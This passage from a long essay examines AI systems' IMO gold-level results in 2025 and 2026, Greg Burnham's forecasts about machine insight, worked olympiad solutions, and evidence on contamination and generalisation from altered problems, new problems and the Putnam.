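He did have one belief about what machines find hard. In July 2025, just before the contest, he said he had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, one-off combinatorics problems that fit no standard method. His main worry had been that an older sort of theorem prover would win gold in an easy year by skipping them. He was wrong about the kind of system that would win gold, but his belief about the problems held until the end of the period his forecast covered, though not after it.

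A low forecast is weak evidence of a person's opinion of machines, as Alexander Wei's case shows. In 2021 his doctoral adviser had him predict AI's progress in mathematics up to July 2025. He guessed that the best model would get 30% on the MATH benchmark, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. He went on to lead the OpenAI team that reached gold that same month. He had misjudged the speed of progress, but that doesn't mean he had shifted a goalpost or thought insight was beyond machines.

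A bad forecast about timing should somewhat reduce confidence in the forecaster's next one. The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts put it at 9%.

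## Did the machines' solutions show insight?

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought gold in 2025 was more likely than the prediction markets did, but he thought it might mean very little. In an Epoch AI article just before the contest, he gave much lower odds for creative solutions than for good scores, and described what he would count as creative. Few other people who judged the machines' proofs had written down their standards beforehand, so his verdict is easier to check than most.

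### What Burnham was looking for

Burnham thought that the easier olympiad problems require little beyond precision and a good knowledge of the competition syllabus. The harder ones also require abstraction, creativity and depth. By abstraction he meant deriving general truths about the subject instead of just manipulating formulas. Creativity meant coming up with something new, and depth meant the number of steps. The hardest problems combine all three, with many steps that each need a new abstraction.

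He called medals "a fickle metric" because the gold cutoff depends only on how the students do, and different things make problems hard for machines. An exam full of long calculations might be very hard for students but easy for a computer, in which case we would learn almost nothing new from the computer winning gold.

| Possible result in 2025 | Burnham's odds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | Google DeepMind announced no score for AlphaProof |
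| AlphaProof impresses with its creativity | 5% | The same |
| An LLM solves three problems | 60% | Two LLMs solved five |
| An LLM finds a creative solution, or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% | Both LLMs solved problem 3 |

The AlphaProof odds were never tested, because they applied only if Google released a result for AlphaProof, and it didn't. Nearly all of the 70% came from a scenario in which AlphaProof solved five or six problems by grinding through them, without a new idea. Something close to that happened at Harmonic, an AI company whose model also writes formal proofs and solved the same five problems as the two LLMs.

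Burnham also said that an LLM solving problem 3 or 6 would at least be a leap forward in writing proofs, because these proofs would be long. If the proof was creative and abstract, he said, "then we're in 'wow' territory", but if the model had ground the answer out, it would mean nothing more than a leap in proof writing.

### AlphaProof's case analysis

His idea of grinding came from AlphaProof's best result, its solution of problem 6 in 2024. Evan Chen (2025) rated that problem 40 in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, which runs from 0 to 60, where 25 is "medium", 40 is "hard" and 50 is "brutal".

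The problem asked for a proof that any function with one given property also has another. A person would prove general facts about such a function, each building on the last, perhaps starting with the fact that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof applied the given property over and over until it had a long, tedious analysis of separate cases. The logic works, but the proof resembles none of the seven solutions in the organizers' guide for markers. Burnham suspected that most mathematicians would call this approach a dead end for most interesting problems.

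AlphaProof failed on two combinatorics problems that year, and Burnham saw no way to solve either by routine work alone. A contestant who didn't notice some deeper structure would get nowhere. One was problem 5, which Chen rated 35 and Burnham called his favorite IMO problem. Burnham ran OpenAI's o4-mini-high model on it 100 times and never got a solution.

People who agree about every line of AlphaProof's proof can still disagree about whether it showed insight, because the word can mean either finding a proof that people need insight to find or finding a proof the way people do. AlphaProof's proof seems to show insight in neither sense. The few students who solved the problem surely needed insight, but more insight wouldn't have led anyone to AlphaProof's proof, because finding it took more patience than a person has.

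(Burnham wondered in a footnote whether the same was true of "move 37", the famous surprise move by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. It might have been "more brute-force than we realize". A written proof at least shows some of the working.)

### The sunny lines

Problem 1 was the easiest problem of the 2025 IMO for students. Chen rated its difficulty 5, the lowest rating he considers fit for the IMO. Yet none of the public models that MathArena tested solved it, and Burnham thought it might be the most interesting of the six problems.

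A triangle of dots has *n* dots along each side, where *n* is at least 3, and exactly *n* different straight lines must together cover every dot. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. How many of the lines can be sunny?

The answer is 0, 1 or 3. *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) begins by showing that when *n* is 4 or more, at least one line must run along a side. With *n* = 4 there are ten dots, nine of them on the edge of the triangle. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two edge dots, so four such lines cover at most eight of the nine. The shortfall grows with *n*, because the edge has 3(*n* − 1) dots and the lines can cover at most 2*n*.

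Removing the line along the side, together with its dots, leaves a smaller triangle with *n* − 1 dots along each side and *n* − 1 lines covering them. The removed line wasn't sunny, so the number of sunny lines hasn't changed. You can repeat this until *n* = 3. Chen states the whole reduction in one sentence.

That leaves six dots and three lines. If one line runs along a side, the other two have to cover the remaining three dots. One of them must pass through two dots, which makes it parallel to a side, and the last line can be sunny or not. That gives 0 or 1 sunny lines. If no line runs along a side, each line has to cover exactly two dots. The only way to do this is to join each corner to the middle dot of the opposite side, which makes all three lines sunny. Adding side lines back, one at a time, gives the same answers for any larger triangle.

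The two gold-level systems reached the same reduction, but they needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen does in a sentence. The contest states the problem in coordinates, where the dots are the points (*a*, *b*) with *a* and *b* positive whole numbers and *a* + *b* at most *n* + 1. If you remove the line *a* = 1, the remaining dots start at *a* = 2. To show that they form the same kind of triangle, you can subtract 1 from every first coordinate, then check that the sum is now at most *n* and that sunny lines stay sunny. The other two sides need their own checks. Chen draws the dots as an equilateral triangle, so all three sides look alike and can be checked at a glance.

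Burnham thought the models lacked the spatial intuition to see the smaller triangle, and guessed that they had needed more thinking time to find an algebraic alternative. That sounds right, but it counts against insight only in the second sense. The one idea needed to solve the problem is that some line must run along a side and can be removed, and the systems had to find it before the algebra could help. A student who couldn't picture the triangle and did the algebra would also get 7 points.

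### "Do the obvious thing"

Chen rated problem 3 at 25, which he defines as the lowest rating at which a member of a top team "could conceivably face difficulty". The problem concerns functions *f* from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers for which *f*(*a*) divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for every *a* and *b*. Contestants must find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) is never more than *cn* for any such *f*.

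This looks forbidding, but the property holds for every *a* and *b*, so a solver can put in any numbers and see what comes out:

1. Put *n* in for both *a* and *b*. It follows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*^*n*.
2. Put in primes. It turns out that either *f*(*n*) = *n* for every *n*, or *f*(*p*) = 1 for every odd prime *p*.
3. In the second case, suppose an odd prime *p* divides *f*(*n*). Put in *n* for *a* and *p* for *b*, and *p* has to divide *p*^*n* − 1, which is impossible. So *f*(*n*) is a power of 2.
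4. Put in 5 for *b*. Now *f*(*n*) divides 5^*n* − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5^*n* − 1 is four times the largest that divides *n*, so *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*.
5. Find a function that reaches this limit. One has the value 1 at every odd number, 16 at 4, and 2 at every other even number.

So *c* is 4. Both systems took this approach, with small variations. OpenAI's proof is written in an odd, clipped style ("impossible. So cannot."), but Burnham found its logic "perfectly human-like".

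His summary of the problem was that "do the obvious thing" works. That is fair for most of the steps but slightly understates the second. Chen's version of that step uses another, very large prime that must not leave remainder 1 when divided by *p*. A theorem of Dirichlet, which Chen lists among the more advanced things a contestant might know, shows that such a prime exists. A well-trained student would think of trying this, but most people who are good at mathematics would not.

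Burnham thought even less of the other three problems the systems solved. Problem 2, in geometry, was a "total grind" for people and machines. (Chen says so many things in the diagram were true that the markers joked it was impossible to make a false conjecture about it.) Problem 4 needed a fair amount of case analysis. Problem 5 was a game in which one player's best strategy is to choose zero until she can win, and the other's is to always choose the largest number allowed.

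### The tiles

Problem 6 was different. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be laid on a 2025 by 2025 grid of squares, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

When *n* is a perfect square, the minimum number of tiles for an *n*-by-*n* grid is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, which is 2,112 for *n* = 2025. The natural first guess, leaving the diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048 tiles, and the gap widens as the grid grows. A 4-by-4 grid shows how to use fewer. Leaving the diagonal uncovered there takes six tiles, but a 2-by-2 tile in the middle, with four 1-by-2 tiles arranged around it like the blades of a pinwheel, leaves one uncovered square in each row and column and uses only five.

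A solver has to find an arrangement with 2,112 tiles and prove that no arrangement uses fewer. The uncovered squares can go in 2025 × 2024 × … × 1 different patterns, and most of these allow many ways of laying the tiles, so a solver can't check them one by one and needs an argument that covers them all. It is hard to prove that 2,112 is the minimum before suspecting that it is, and a solver who has missed the clever arrangement will waste time trying to prove a false bound.

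No LLM found even the number. Chen rated the problem 50, and only two other IMO problems since 2000 had received that rating from him. Burnham thought it needed a lot of abstraction, creativity and depth all at once, and that a somewhat easier problem of the same character would have told us more. (Chen noticed, too late to help anyone, that the floor of the airport nearest to the exam is laid in the winning pattern.)

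### Did Burnham judge his own forecast fairly?

Burnham had put the chance of an LLM solving problem 3 at no more than 5%, and two of them did. In his August 7 follow-up for Epoch AI, he nevertheless concluded, without mentioning the 5%, that we learn "little about capabilities progress" from the gold medals.

His defense, in effect, is that problem 3 held a place usually given to a hard problem but wasn't hard itself. Chen's table supports him. Of the 25 third problems from 2000 to 2024, Chen rated 20 at 35 or higher and only two at 25. The students' marks support him too, since problem 3 had the highest average score of any third or sixth problem since 2000. Burnham plainly meant the sort of problem usually found in those places when he wrote "P3 or P6".

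Chen is also a credible source. He defined his scale before the contest, and as a coach of the US team and an IMO marker, he had no obvious reason to make the machines look worse. But he could only rate the 2025 problems after the exam, and he himself warns against relying on the ratings: "These ratings are a whole lot of nonsense. Don't take them seriously."

However, Chen rates problems by how hard they are for well-trained students, and Burnham warned, when discussing medals, that different things are hard for machines. If he is right, a low rating can't show that a problem was easy for a machine. No public model solved problem 1, rated 5, in MathArena's test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in at least one of its four attempts. The ratings don't measure creativity either. Chen raises a rating for fiddly details even when the method is routine. He also lowers it a bit when a solution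 is very short, however tricky, because some contestant will find it. A problem can get a low rating and still depend on a real idea, as the sunny lines problem does.

The easy exam doesn't fully justify Burnham's 5% forecast, even if it explains the result. Burnham knew that Google's Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 that spring. In six of the 25 years in Chen's table, problem 3 or problem 6 was rated 30 or lower, so the chance of getting such an easy one was about 24%. If all of Burnham's 5% had come from those years, an LLM would have had only about a one-in-five chance of solving such a problem, with no probability left for a creative solution. One in five seems too low for a kind of problem that a model had just solved.

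Burnham also argued that earlier models already had most of what they needed and that the gold medals realized a "latent potential". Huang and Yang gave this a good deal of support when they got five solutions from models that anyone could use. But the argument is about when the machines became this good, and it doesn't make their proofs less impressive. Burnham granted that Deep Think's earlier success "could just mean that Deep Think was impressive back in May".

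Burnham also took the machines' proof of problem 3 as a sign that the problem was straightforward, because it looked like a person's, and their proof of problem 1 as a sign of missing intuition, because it didn't. Before the contest, he had likewise expected that any AlphaProof solution missing from the markers' guide would probably be dull. The weakness of this approach is that a determined reader could discount any proof in one of these two ways. Burnham escapes this objection because he had named a kind of problem for which neither discount would work. If an LLM solved something like his favorite from 2024, where grinding doesn't help and there is no obvious next step, he would call it "qualitatively new". After the 2025 contest he tried the public version of Deep Think on that problem six times, and it failed each time.

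He also gave the machines credit for reliability. Each could submit only one answer per problem, and each wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary prose that no program can check. He called this "a real accomplishment". This conclusion follows from what he had said beforehand a medal for an LLM would mean, so he didn't replace his test with a harder one. But he didn't admit that he had given a 5% chance to something that happened, which he could have done in a sentence alongside his good explanation.

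### "Genuinely creative proofs"

OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, saw creativity in the same five proofs. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who called them "genuinely creative proofs" at a level reached only by "an elite handful of pre-college prodigies". Alexander Wei wrote in a thread reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that IMO problems demand "a new level of sustained creative thinking" compared with earlier benchmarks.

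Neither man was a neutral judge, and neither pointed to a specific step in a proof. Wei was describing what the problems require, which isn't quite the same as describing what the model did. Bubeck's claim is stronger. His best example would probably be the reduction in problem 1, but it would be an awkward one, because most of the students found that problem the easiest.

Still, Bubeck and Burnham disagree less than they seem to. Bubeck was amazed that a language model, which is so unlike a mathematician, could write these proofs at all, so he can hardly have meant that it works like one. He must have been using insight, or creativity, in the first sense. Burnham was too, but with a stricter standard. He wanted a proof that even a well-trained student would need a new idea to find, and he didn't think any of the five qualified.

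Nobody could tell from the proofs whether the models had insight in the second sense. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the model "thinks for hours", but the company published only a few pages per problem. Burnham thought the clipped style might be closer to a raw chain of thought (the working text that a model writes before its answer) than to a finished proof, but he didn't know. Human proofs don't show how they were found either. Chen's solutions mix his own work with ideas from the organizers and from other people online, and they are much tidier than anyone's scrap paper. A student who tries 40 substitutions without any plan and notices that the 41st works will get full marks, so the olympiad has never tested for insight in the sense of reaching a solution by a particular mental route.

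### A hard combinatorics problem in 2026

The following year's exam was much closer to what Burnham had wanted. In its third problem, a game, Liu Bang marks up to *n* points on a stick, and then Xiang Yu marks up to *n* more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. Contestants had to find how much of the stick Liu can be sure of getting.

Suppose each player has two marks. If Liu divides the stick into equal thirds, Xiang cuts one third in half. The four pieces then form two equal pairs, so each player gets half the stick. Liu does better by dividing it in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which guarantees him four sevenths. Chen (2026) proves in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* that making each piece twice as long as the one before is always best, and that with *n* marks each, Liu's share is 2^*n* / (2^(*n*+1) − 1).

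As with the tiles, a proof has two halves. The first must show that Xiang has a reply to every possible division. He looks for two separate groups of Liu's segments that have nearly the same total length. He imagines laying the groups side by side and cuts each one wherever the other has a joint, so that the pieces come in equal pairs. He then halves any segments that belong to neither group. The players take one piece from each pair, and Liu gains at most the difference between the two groups. Liu's *n* + 1 segments can form 2^(*n*+1) different groups, counting the empty one, and all their totals lie between 0 and the length of the stick, so two of the totals must be very close together.

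Doubling the lengths spaces these totals as evenly as possible, which is why it is Liu's best choice. The second half of the proof has to show that Xiang can't then do better with a quite different set of cuts. Chen does this by drawing a network that links the segments from which successive pieces came. He adds that a simpler proof by induction is possible, but only if the solver first states the claim for every division, not just the doubling one. Generalizing the claim in this way is a good example of what Burnham called abstraction.

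Chen gives an example, a stick in five pieces, for which every version of the obvious approach fails. Many people proposed this approach, in which Xiang at each step takes the two longest pieces and either halves one or cuts the longer down to match the shorter.

His notes don't include difficulty ratings, but the students found the problem hard, and half of them got zero. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that two of the six Americans solved it completely, and the IMO's table for China, the winning team, shows four. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad, only one of the six British students solved it, and the other five got one point between them.

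In Cline's test of eight public models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 got 7 points on the problem and Claude Fable 5 got 6. The other five got between 0 and 3. Cline marked generously, but Xiaohongshu said the IMO's organizers had awarded it a perfect score, which includes full marks on this problem.

Half the students also got nothing on Problem 6. It concerns a sequence that starts from any whole number greater than 1, where each new term is the next number that shares a factor with every earlier term. Starting from 15, the sequence is 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40 and so on, which are the numbers from 15 up that are divisible by 6, 10 or 15. Contestants had to prove that every such sequence settles into a repeating pattern of this kind. The main idea is that only finitely many primes matter. Some of the IMO's markers tried to prove a more abstract version that ignored the order of the numbers,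 but that version was false. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got full marks on the problem.

Burnham's reason for distrusting medals also looks weaker for this exam, because people and machines mostly struggled with the same problems. GLM 5.2, one of the less capable models in Cline's test, got 7 points on each of problems 1, 4 and 5 and nothing on the other three. Those three were also the hardest for the students, whose median marks on them were 1, 0 and 0. The year before, in 2025, no public model solved the problem that people found easiest.

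Cline gave each model the problem, one instruction and a tool for submitting its answer, with no internet access. This setup rules out much outside help, but it doesn't show how a model came up with its proof. It is hard to see how anyone could solve the stick problem by checking cases, since there are infinitely many ways to divide a stick and the proof has to work for every *n*. People need an idea to find such a proof, and the machines found one, so their solutions to this problem showed insight in the first sense. Someone might object that the idea was a familiar trick in a new setting, but that objection applies more to the contest than to the solutions.

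Few people have had to take anything back. Davis and Marcus had not named a test of creativity that a proof could pass. Burnham doesn't seem to have published a verdict on the 2026 solutions. By the standard he set in 2025, he has good reason to be impressed. That wouldn't require him to change his mind, because he added "Maybe next year" when he gave an LLM a 5% chance that summer of finding a creative solution or solving a hard problem.

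## Are competition problems a closed genre?

The proof that Xiang Yu can limit Liu Bang's share of the stick rests on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. The application was new, but olympiad coaches teach the principle to beginners. Some skeptics think most contest problems similarly apply familiar methods in new ways. In their view the olympiad is a closed genre, with a fixed syllabus, known methods and guaranteed short solutions, so a machine can master it by practice without becoming good at anything else.

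### The case for calling it closed

The problems come from four areas of school mathematics. The jury has seen a solution to each one, and the solution has to be short enough for a student to find in an afternoon. A former member of South Korea's team put the limit at about a page. So even a contestant who is stuck knows that a short argument exists and that it needs no advanced theory.

There is also plenty to practice on. *RIMO* (2025), a set of test problems for AI, includes 456 proof problems from IMO material dating from 1959 to 2023, and national contests have published many more. The solutions also tend to resemble one another. Luong, Hwang and colleagues note in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that a marking scheme usually covers the one or two most common approaches to a problem, and that solutions rarely fall completely outside it.

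Google DeepMind prepared its gold-level model, which Luong and colleagues worked on, for competition problems. The company gave it worked solutions and general tips, and tested 170 internal systems on olympiad-style proofs while developing it. OpenAI said its model wasn't specific to the IMO, but the company had also collected good mathematical data and trained the model on it. A skeptic could compare both models to a spell-checker that wins a spelling contest because it has a word list.

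Parts of this argument predate the gold medal. In 2020, Daniel Selsam told Quanta Magazine that he knew of no harder kind of problem that bright people "can be taught to solve somewhat reliably". His team planned to collect detailed proofs of old problems, distill the techniques, and train a system to search for a combination that would solve a new one. That plan makes sense only if the techniques recur. But Selsam also said that the detailed proofs themselves were too specialized to help with the next problem, so he wasn't claiming that a machine could succeed by memorizing them.

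### A calculation from 2022

The jury member who questioned Paul Christiano's forecast in 2022 made the argument more precise. People who choose contest problems don't mind if a problem has a mechanical solution, as long as it would take a good student more than a few hours. For a program, a calculation of that length is no obstacle. The jury member went through the 2015 exam on this basis:

| Problem in 2015 | How a program might solve it | Points |
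|---|---|---|
| 1, easy combinatorics | Methods like those then succeeding at programming contests | 7 |
| 2, number theory | A dedicated equation solver | 7 |
| 3, geometry | Turn the diagram into equations and solve them | 7 |
| 4, geometry | The same | 7 |
| 5, an equation for an unknown function | Routine methods for a familiar type | 7 |
| 6, hard combinatorics | No mechanical method | 0 |
| Total | | 35 |

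Problem 2 in *IMO 2015* (Law, 2015) is to find all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that *ab* − *c*, *bc* − *a* and *ca* − *b* are all powers of 2. By trying small numbers, a computer can immediately find (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 3), (2, 6, 11) and (3, 5, 7), along with their reorderings. It still has to prove that there are no others, but it can do much of that by splitting the problem into cases.

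The program could even have failed one of the first five problems, since 28 points would have earned gold in 2015. Solving the two geometry problems, the easy combinatorics problem and either of the other two would have been enough.

The jury member expected a general problem-solver to have a smaller gap between winning gold and solving the hardest problem, but the language models of 2025 had the same gap as this imagined bundle of solvers. A year later, several models solved the stick problem, the kind of combinatorics problem counted as out of reach in the calculation.

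### Students practice too

Human medalists also train on old problems. People were already arguing about this in 2023, when the $500 bet was made public. One reader guessed that someone who had read every published olympiad problem would find a couple of problems on a new exam that needed little creativity, but not enough for gold. Others answered that this was already true of students. One knew a medalist who had read dozens of olympiad books on geometry alone.

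Medalists practice too, so if practice disqualifies the model, it should also disqualify them. A model can read nearly everything, which no student could do, but this difference concerns how it acquired the skill. It doesn't explain how knowing old solutions would let a model solve the six new problems the IMO sets each year.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has pointed out that most strong mathematics majors could not solve five of the six problems. They know the syllabus and a great deal beyond it, so knowing the methods isn't enough. But a skeptic can use the same fact. If people who are good at university mathematics can't do olympiad problems, then olympiad skill must be partly separate, and a machine might have it without being good at university mathematics.

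Both sides can therefore accept Litt's point and still disagree about what else a gold-level machine can do. If it has learned only the genre, its scores should fall sharply on problems altered so that familiar solutions fail, or on problems from outside competitions.

### Ruling out contamination

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, undermines this kind of test because the model may be remembering a solution when it appears to be finding one. The cleanest way to rule it out is to use a model that was finished before the problems were published. The gold-level runs of 2025 came close to this, since both companies announced their scores within a week of the exam.

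A model's official cutoff date is a much weaker guarantee. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the theory paper of the International Physics Olympiad held in July 2025. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a cutoff of January 2025, but a cutoff usually describes only the first stage of training. Google released the model in February 2026 and could have added newer material, including the exam, in later stages. The score is encouraging but inconclusive evidence that the skill extends to physics.

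Another approach is to estimate how much contamination helps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares scores on contest problems from before and after each model's cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.01 points higher on the older problems, about a seventh of the marks available. The advantage was 0.44 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek's R1. Some of this may be due to older exams being easier, because the gap was mixed or reversed on some contests. On IMO problems, however, it appeared for all three models. An advantage of this size could easily raise a score from silver to gold, but it couldn't enable a model to write proofs if it otherwise couldn't.

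### Altered problems

Researchers can also change an old problem so that a model that has only memorized the published answer will get it wrong. Luong and colleagues did this with 400 short-answer olympiad problems. One, from Austria, asked for the largest possible value of *x* + *y* + *z* when the three numbers are positive and 16*xyz* = (*x* + *y*)²(*x* + *z*)². The answer is 4. The altered version asks for the largest perimeter of a triangle whose sides satisfy *a*²*b*² = 2(*a* + *b* − *c*)(*b* + *c* − *a*)(*c* + *a* − *b*). If you call the three brackets *x*, *y* and *z*, you get the original equation with 32 in place of 16, and the answer becomes 8.

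The five models tested on both versions scored 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points lower on the altered problems. Grok 4, for example, fell from 75.0% to 73.1%. (The paper's text mentions a gap as high as 11.2% for o4-mini, but its table shows a fall from 71.4% to 67.9%.) Some of the alterations also added irrelevant information or an extra step, so even these small losses aren't entirely due to memorization.

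The models did much worse on one problem in the same paper's set of proofs. In a well-known Russian inequality, three positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 3, and the sum of their square roots is at least *ab* + *bc* + *ca*. The altered version makes them add up to 1 and adjusts the constant to match. Anyone who knows the original can recover it by multiplying each number by 3. None of the models got even partial credit, which is a poor result, but also a strange one if they had mastered the genre by memorizing it.

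Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a larger test on the Putnam, a contest for university students in North America. They took 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 and made five new versions of each. Four only renamed the variables, sometimes with misleading words or strings of random letters. The fifth changed the setting and the answer but kept the overall plan of the proof. They gave all the problems, original and new, to 18 models.

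Renaming lowered no model's score by more than 5.6 points, but rewriting lowered the scores of the five strongest models by 12 to 15 points each. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4% to 63.5%. Hao and colleagues conclude that even the best models have trouble transferring a plan to a new setting, which is close to what one would expect if competition problems were a closed genre.

But many of the rewritten problems are harder than the originals. In a 1938 problem about the best proportions for a buoy made of a cylinder with a cone at each end, the answer is (2/5)√5. The rewrite removes one cone and changes the area to be painted, and the answer becomes the root of a cubic equation, roughly 1.552. The method is the same, but there are more chances to make a mistake.

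To check for this, the researchers had another model compare the two versions of every problem without knowing which was the original. It judged 537 pairs to be equally difficult. On those pairs, the 18 models' average score fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, compared with about 10 points on the whole set. So most of the fall on the whole set seems to come from added difficulty. But 3.4 points is still about a sixth of the original average, and scores fell for 17 of the 18 models.

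The strongest evidence for the skeptics comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model. On the 76 problems where it gave usable answers to both versions, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9%. The sample is small and includes the harder rewrites, but the model went from right to wrong on 24 problems and from wrong to right on only six. If this weakness steadily shrank as models improved, its accuracy should have fallen less than that of older models.

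Changes to the text alone hurt models' performance less. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on contest problems scrambled in ways a person could easily undo, and Hao and colleagues summarize the result by calling the leading models "largely resilient".

### New problems

An altered problem still has a published relative. To avoid this, IMO medalists wrote 18 new olympiad problems for Luong and colleagues, and human experts marked the models' proofs. The same test included six altered problems from the 2024 IMO and the six original problems of the 2025 USAMO. These are some of the scores:

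| System | 18 new problems | Altered IMO 2024 | USAMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, gold-level version | 61.1% | 76.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, public version | 31.7% | 40.5% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's routine | 17.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5 | 15.9% | 33.3% | 19.0% |
| o3 | 15.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 11.1% | 7.1% | 76.2% |

Grok 4 Heavy's results support the skeptics. It was the best of the six systems on the USAMO but the worst on new problems. Three of its 18 attempts failed for technical reasons and counted as zero, but full marks on all three would have raised its score only to 27.8%. The most likely explanation is that it overfit to the USAMO problems, which had been online since March.

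The gold-level model scored only about eight percentage points lower on the new problems than on the USAMO, or roughly half a problem on a six-problem exam. It did even better on the altered IMO. The comparison with the USAMO is uncertain because the new problems may be easier or harder. Google DeepMind had also used this collection to guide the model's development, so the problems were less new to its model than to any other. Even with a generous allowance for that, the model doesn't seem to have needed to see the answers beforehand.

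In *EEFSUVA*, Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner (2025) argue that tests of AI draw too heavily on the IMO and similar contests. To find unfamiliar problems, they chose 39 with numerical answers, mostly from little-known olympiads in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. GPT-5 Thinking solved 14 of the 39 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none, though both had scored 90% or more on a short-answer contest at Brown University.

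The argument predicts a sharp fall, but this one is suspiciously large. Khatibi and colleagues hand-picked problems that need an unusual extra step, and a model that gets most Putnam problems right shouldn't score zero on 39 problems unless the selection happened to favor ones it fails. GPT-5's 36% is also close to the 38% it got on the 2025 IMO, though the IMO marks were for complete proofs.

Their best evidence is a single example. While working on a game with boxes of coins, Gemini described the problem as one from an official IMO shortlist. When its analysis contradicted the answer it remembered, it said the analysis "might be flawed". A student who has read too many old papers can make the same mistake, but the example shows reliance on a list in the model's own reasoning, and it is more convincing than the zero.

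### The Putnam

The Putnam itself is a better test of the fixed syllabus. About half of its past problems involve analysis, the theory behind calculus, which the IMO leaves out. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* reports that 4,329 students took the six-hour, 12-problem exam on December 6, 2025, and that the top score was 110 out of 120.

Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* says that its system had solved eight of the 12 by the end of the competition and solved the other four over the following days. Lean checked the proofs, and nobody could have trained a model on the first eight because the exam was still going on. That makes this one of the cleanest results available. Other systems soon did about as well with more time:

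- *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports 11 problems solved within nine hours.
- *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports all 12, using a public model, Claude Opus 4.5.
- *LEAP* (2026) also reports all 12, and nine for Aristotle, Harmonic's prover.

These are formal provers, so their results don't directly show how far the prose-writing models of July 2025 could have gone. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (Bieganowski, Strzelecki and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about prose models. It reports that models solved most of a set of 96 original problems in the style of the Putnam. It also cites MathArena's finding that models earned over 90% on a 2025 contest for university students, far more than any public model scored on that year's IMO. Bieganowski and colleagues think the difference arises because IMO problems demand more originality, while university contests reward skill with academic material.

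A formal prover shows the same pattern. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) reports solving 11 of 12 Putnam problems but only three of six from the 2026 USAMO, which took place after the training cutoff of every model it uses. Contamination might have helped with the Putnam, and olympiad combinatorics is awkward to handle in Lean. Even so, the system did worse on a new olympiad than on the Putnam, which includes material outside the olympiad syllabus. We would expect the reverse from a system that had mastered only olympiads.

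Old results can make the genre look more closed than it is. In May 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* called talk of models solving olympiad problems "premature". It cited a study of o1, o3-mini and other models of that generation, in which o1's full solution was right only 12.5% of the time when its final answer was right. That was a serious criticism of o1, but the gold-level scores were already ten months old when the paper appeared.

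### "Closed, and therefore no evidence of generality"

The olympiad is a fairly closed genre. Its syllabus hardly changes, its tricks recur, and setters know the answer to every problem they set. The objection is weak in what it concludes from this, because success at the olympiad was decent evidence of success at other contest mathematics, at least for the strongest systems. A system that could solve only olympiad problems would not be expected to solve eight new Putnam problems in an afternoon, or to lose the equivalent of only half a problem on a set of six new ones written by medalists.

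The objection was often right for weaker systems. Someone who saw only Grok 4 Heavy's 76% on the USAMO would have badly overestimated the model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 24-point fall suggests that the problem persisted in newer models. It is reasonable to discount a high score on problems that have been online for months, but not to apply the same discount to a fresh exam.

This objection is respectable by the standards applied to Ruth, the driving instructor. People gave the reasons for it years before the gold-level scores, and it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong. The prediction was wrong for the Putnam, and anyone who still holds the objection should concede that. They could still argue that contests in general are the closed genre, since the Putnam also has short solutions and an archive of old papers. AI's results on open research problems are the natural test of that broader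 claim.

One reader of the 2023 bet suggested a more direct experiment, requiring an AI to win gold without training on any contest problems, and gave this a 30–35% chance of happening by 2026. Another reader called the condition ridiculous, because IMO contestants themselves work through nearly all the old IMO problems. No company is known to have tried the experiment, and a failure would be hard to interpret without a comparison to talented students who had never seen a past paper.

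## Does success on timed problems carry over to research?

A statement that a research mathematician tries to prove may be false, badly framed, or beyond anyone's methods for another century. Olympiad problems carry none of these risks, because the people who set them already have solutions. Many mathematicians who admired the gold-level scores of 2025 thought this difference mattered far more than the exam conditions did. AI systems have since challenged their doubts about research much more strongly than most of them expected.

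### An old warning

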